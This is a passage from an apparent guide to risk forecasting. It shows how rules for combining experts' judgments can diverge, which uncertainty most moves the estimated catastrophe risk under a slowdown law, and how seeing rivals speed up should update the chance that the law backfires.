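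Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability, and that standard rules for combining experts' judgments can give different results. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe, and each assigns the rest of their certainty to there not being one. One rule puts the combined plausibility of catastrophe at 4 percent. Another puts it at 32 percent because it treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance. A report that combines experts' estimates should therefore also show each expert's own estimate.

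### The observation that would change the forecast most

To find out which uncertainty matters most, the forecaster can vary one input at a time and keep the others at their original values.

| Input in the first example | Range tried | Average risk with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of backfire | 5% to 35% | 14.5% to 24.2% |
| m if the law helps | 0.3 to 0.7 | 13.5% to 18.7% |
| m if the law backfires | 1.5 to 4 | 14.7% to 17.8% |

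The average is above 20 percent only because the response might backfire. The most valuable observation is therefore one that would show whether it is backfiring, such as how rivals behave after a limited slowdown begins.

Suppose rivals have an 80 percent chance of visibly speeding up if the law is backfiring, and a 15 percent chance if it isn't. With a 10 percent chance of backfire, the law backfires in 100 of 1,000 cases. Rivals speed up in 80 of those and in 135 of the other 900. A forecaster who sees rivals speed up should therefore raise the chance of backfire to 80 in 215, or 37 percent. The average risk with the law then becomes 24.2 percent, and the law no longer looks worthwhile. If rivals don't speed up, the chance of backfire falls to 2.5 percent and the average risk to 13.9 percent.

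The result depends on how likely rivals were to speed up anyway. If cheaper chips gave them a 50 percent chance of speeding up even when the law was not backfiring, seeing them do so would raise the estimated chance of backfire to only 15 percent, still below the break-even point. Researchers would therefore need records of rivals' plans from before the slowdown.

Such an observation is more useful if legislators can reverse the law. If they could repeal it as soon as rivals sped up, and repeal returned the risk to 20 percent, the expected risk would fall from 16.1 to 15.2 percent. The reduction would be smaller if the rivals kept racing after the repeal.
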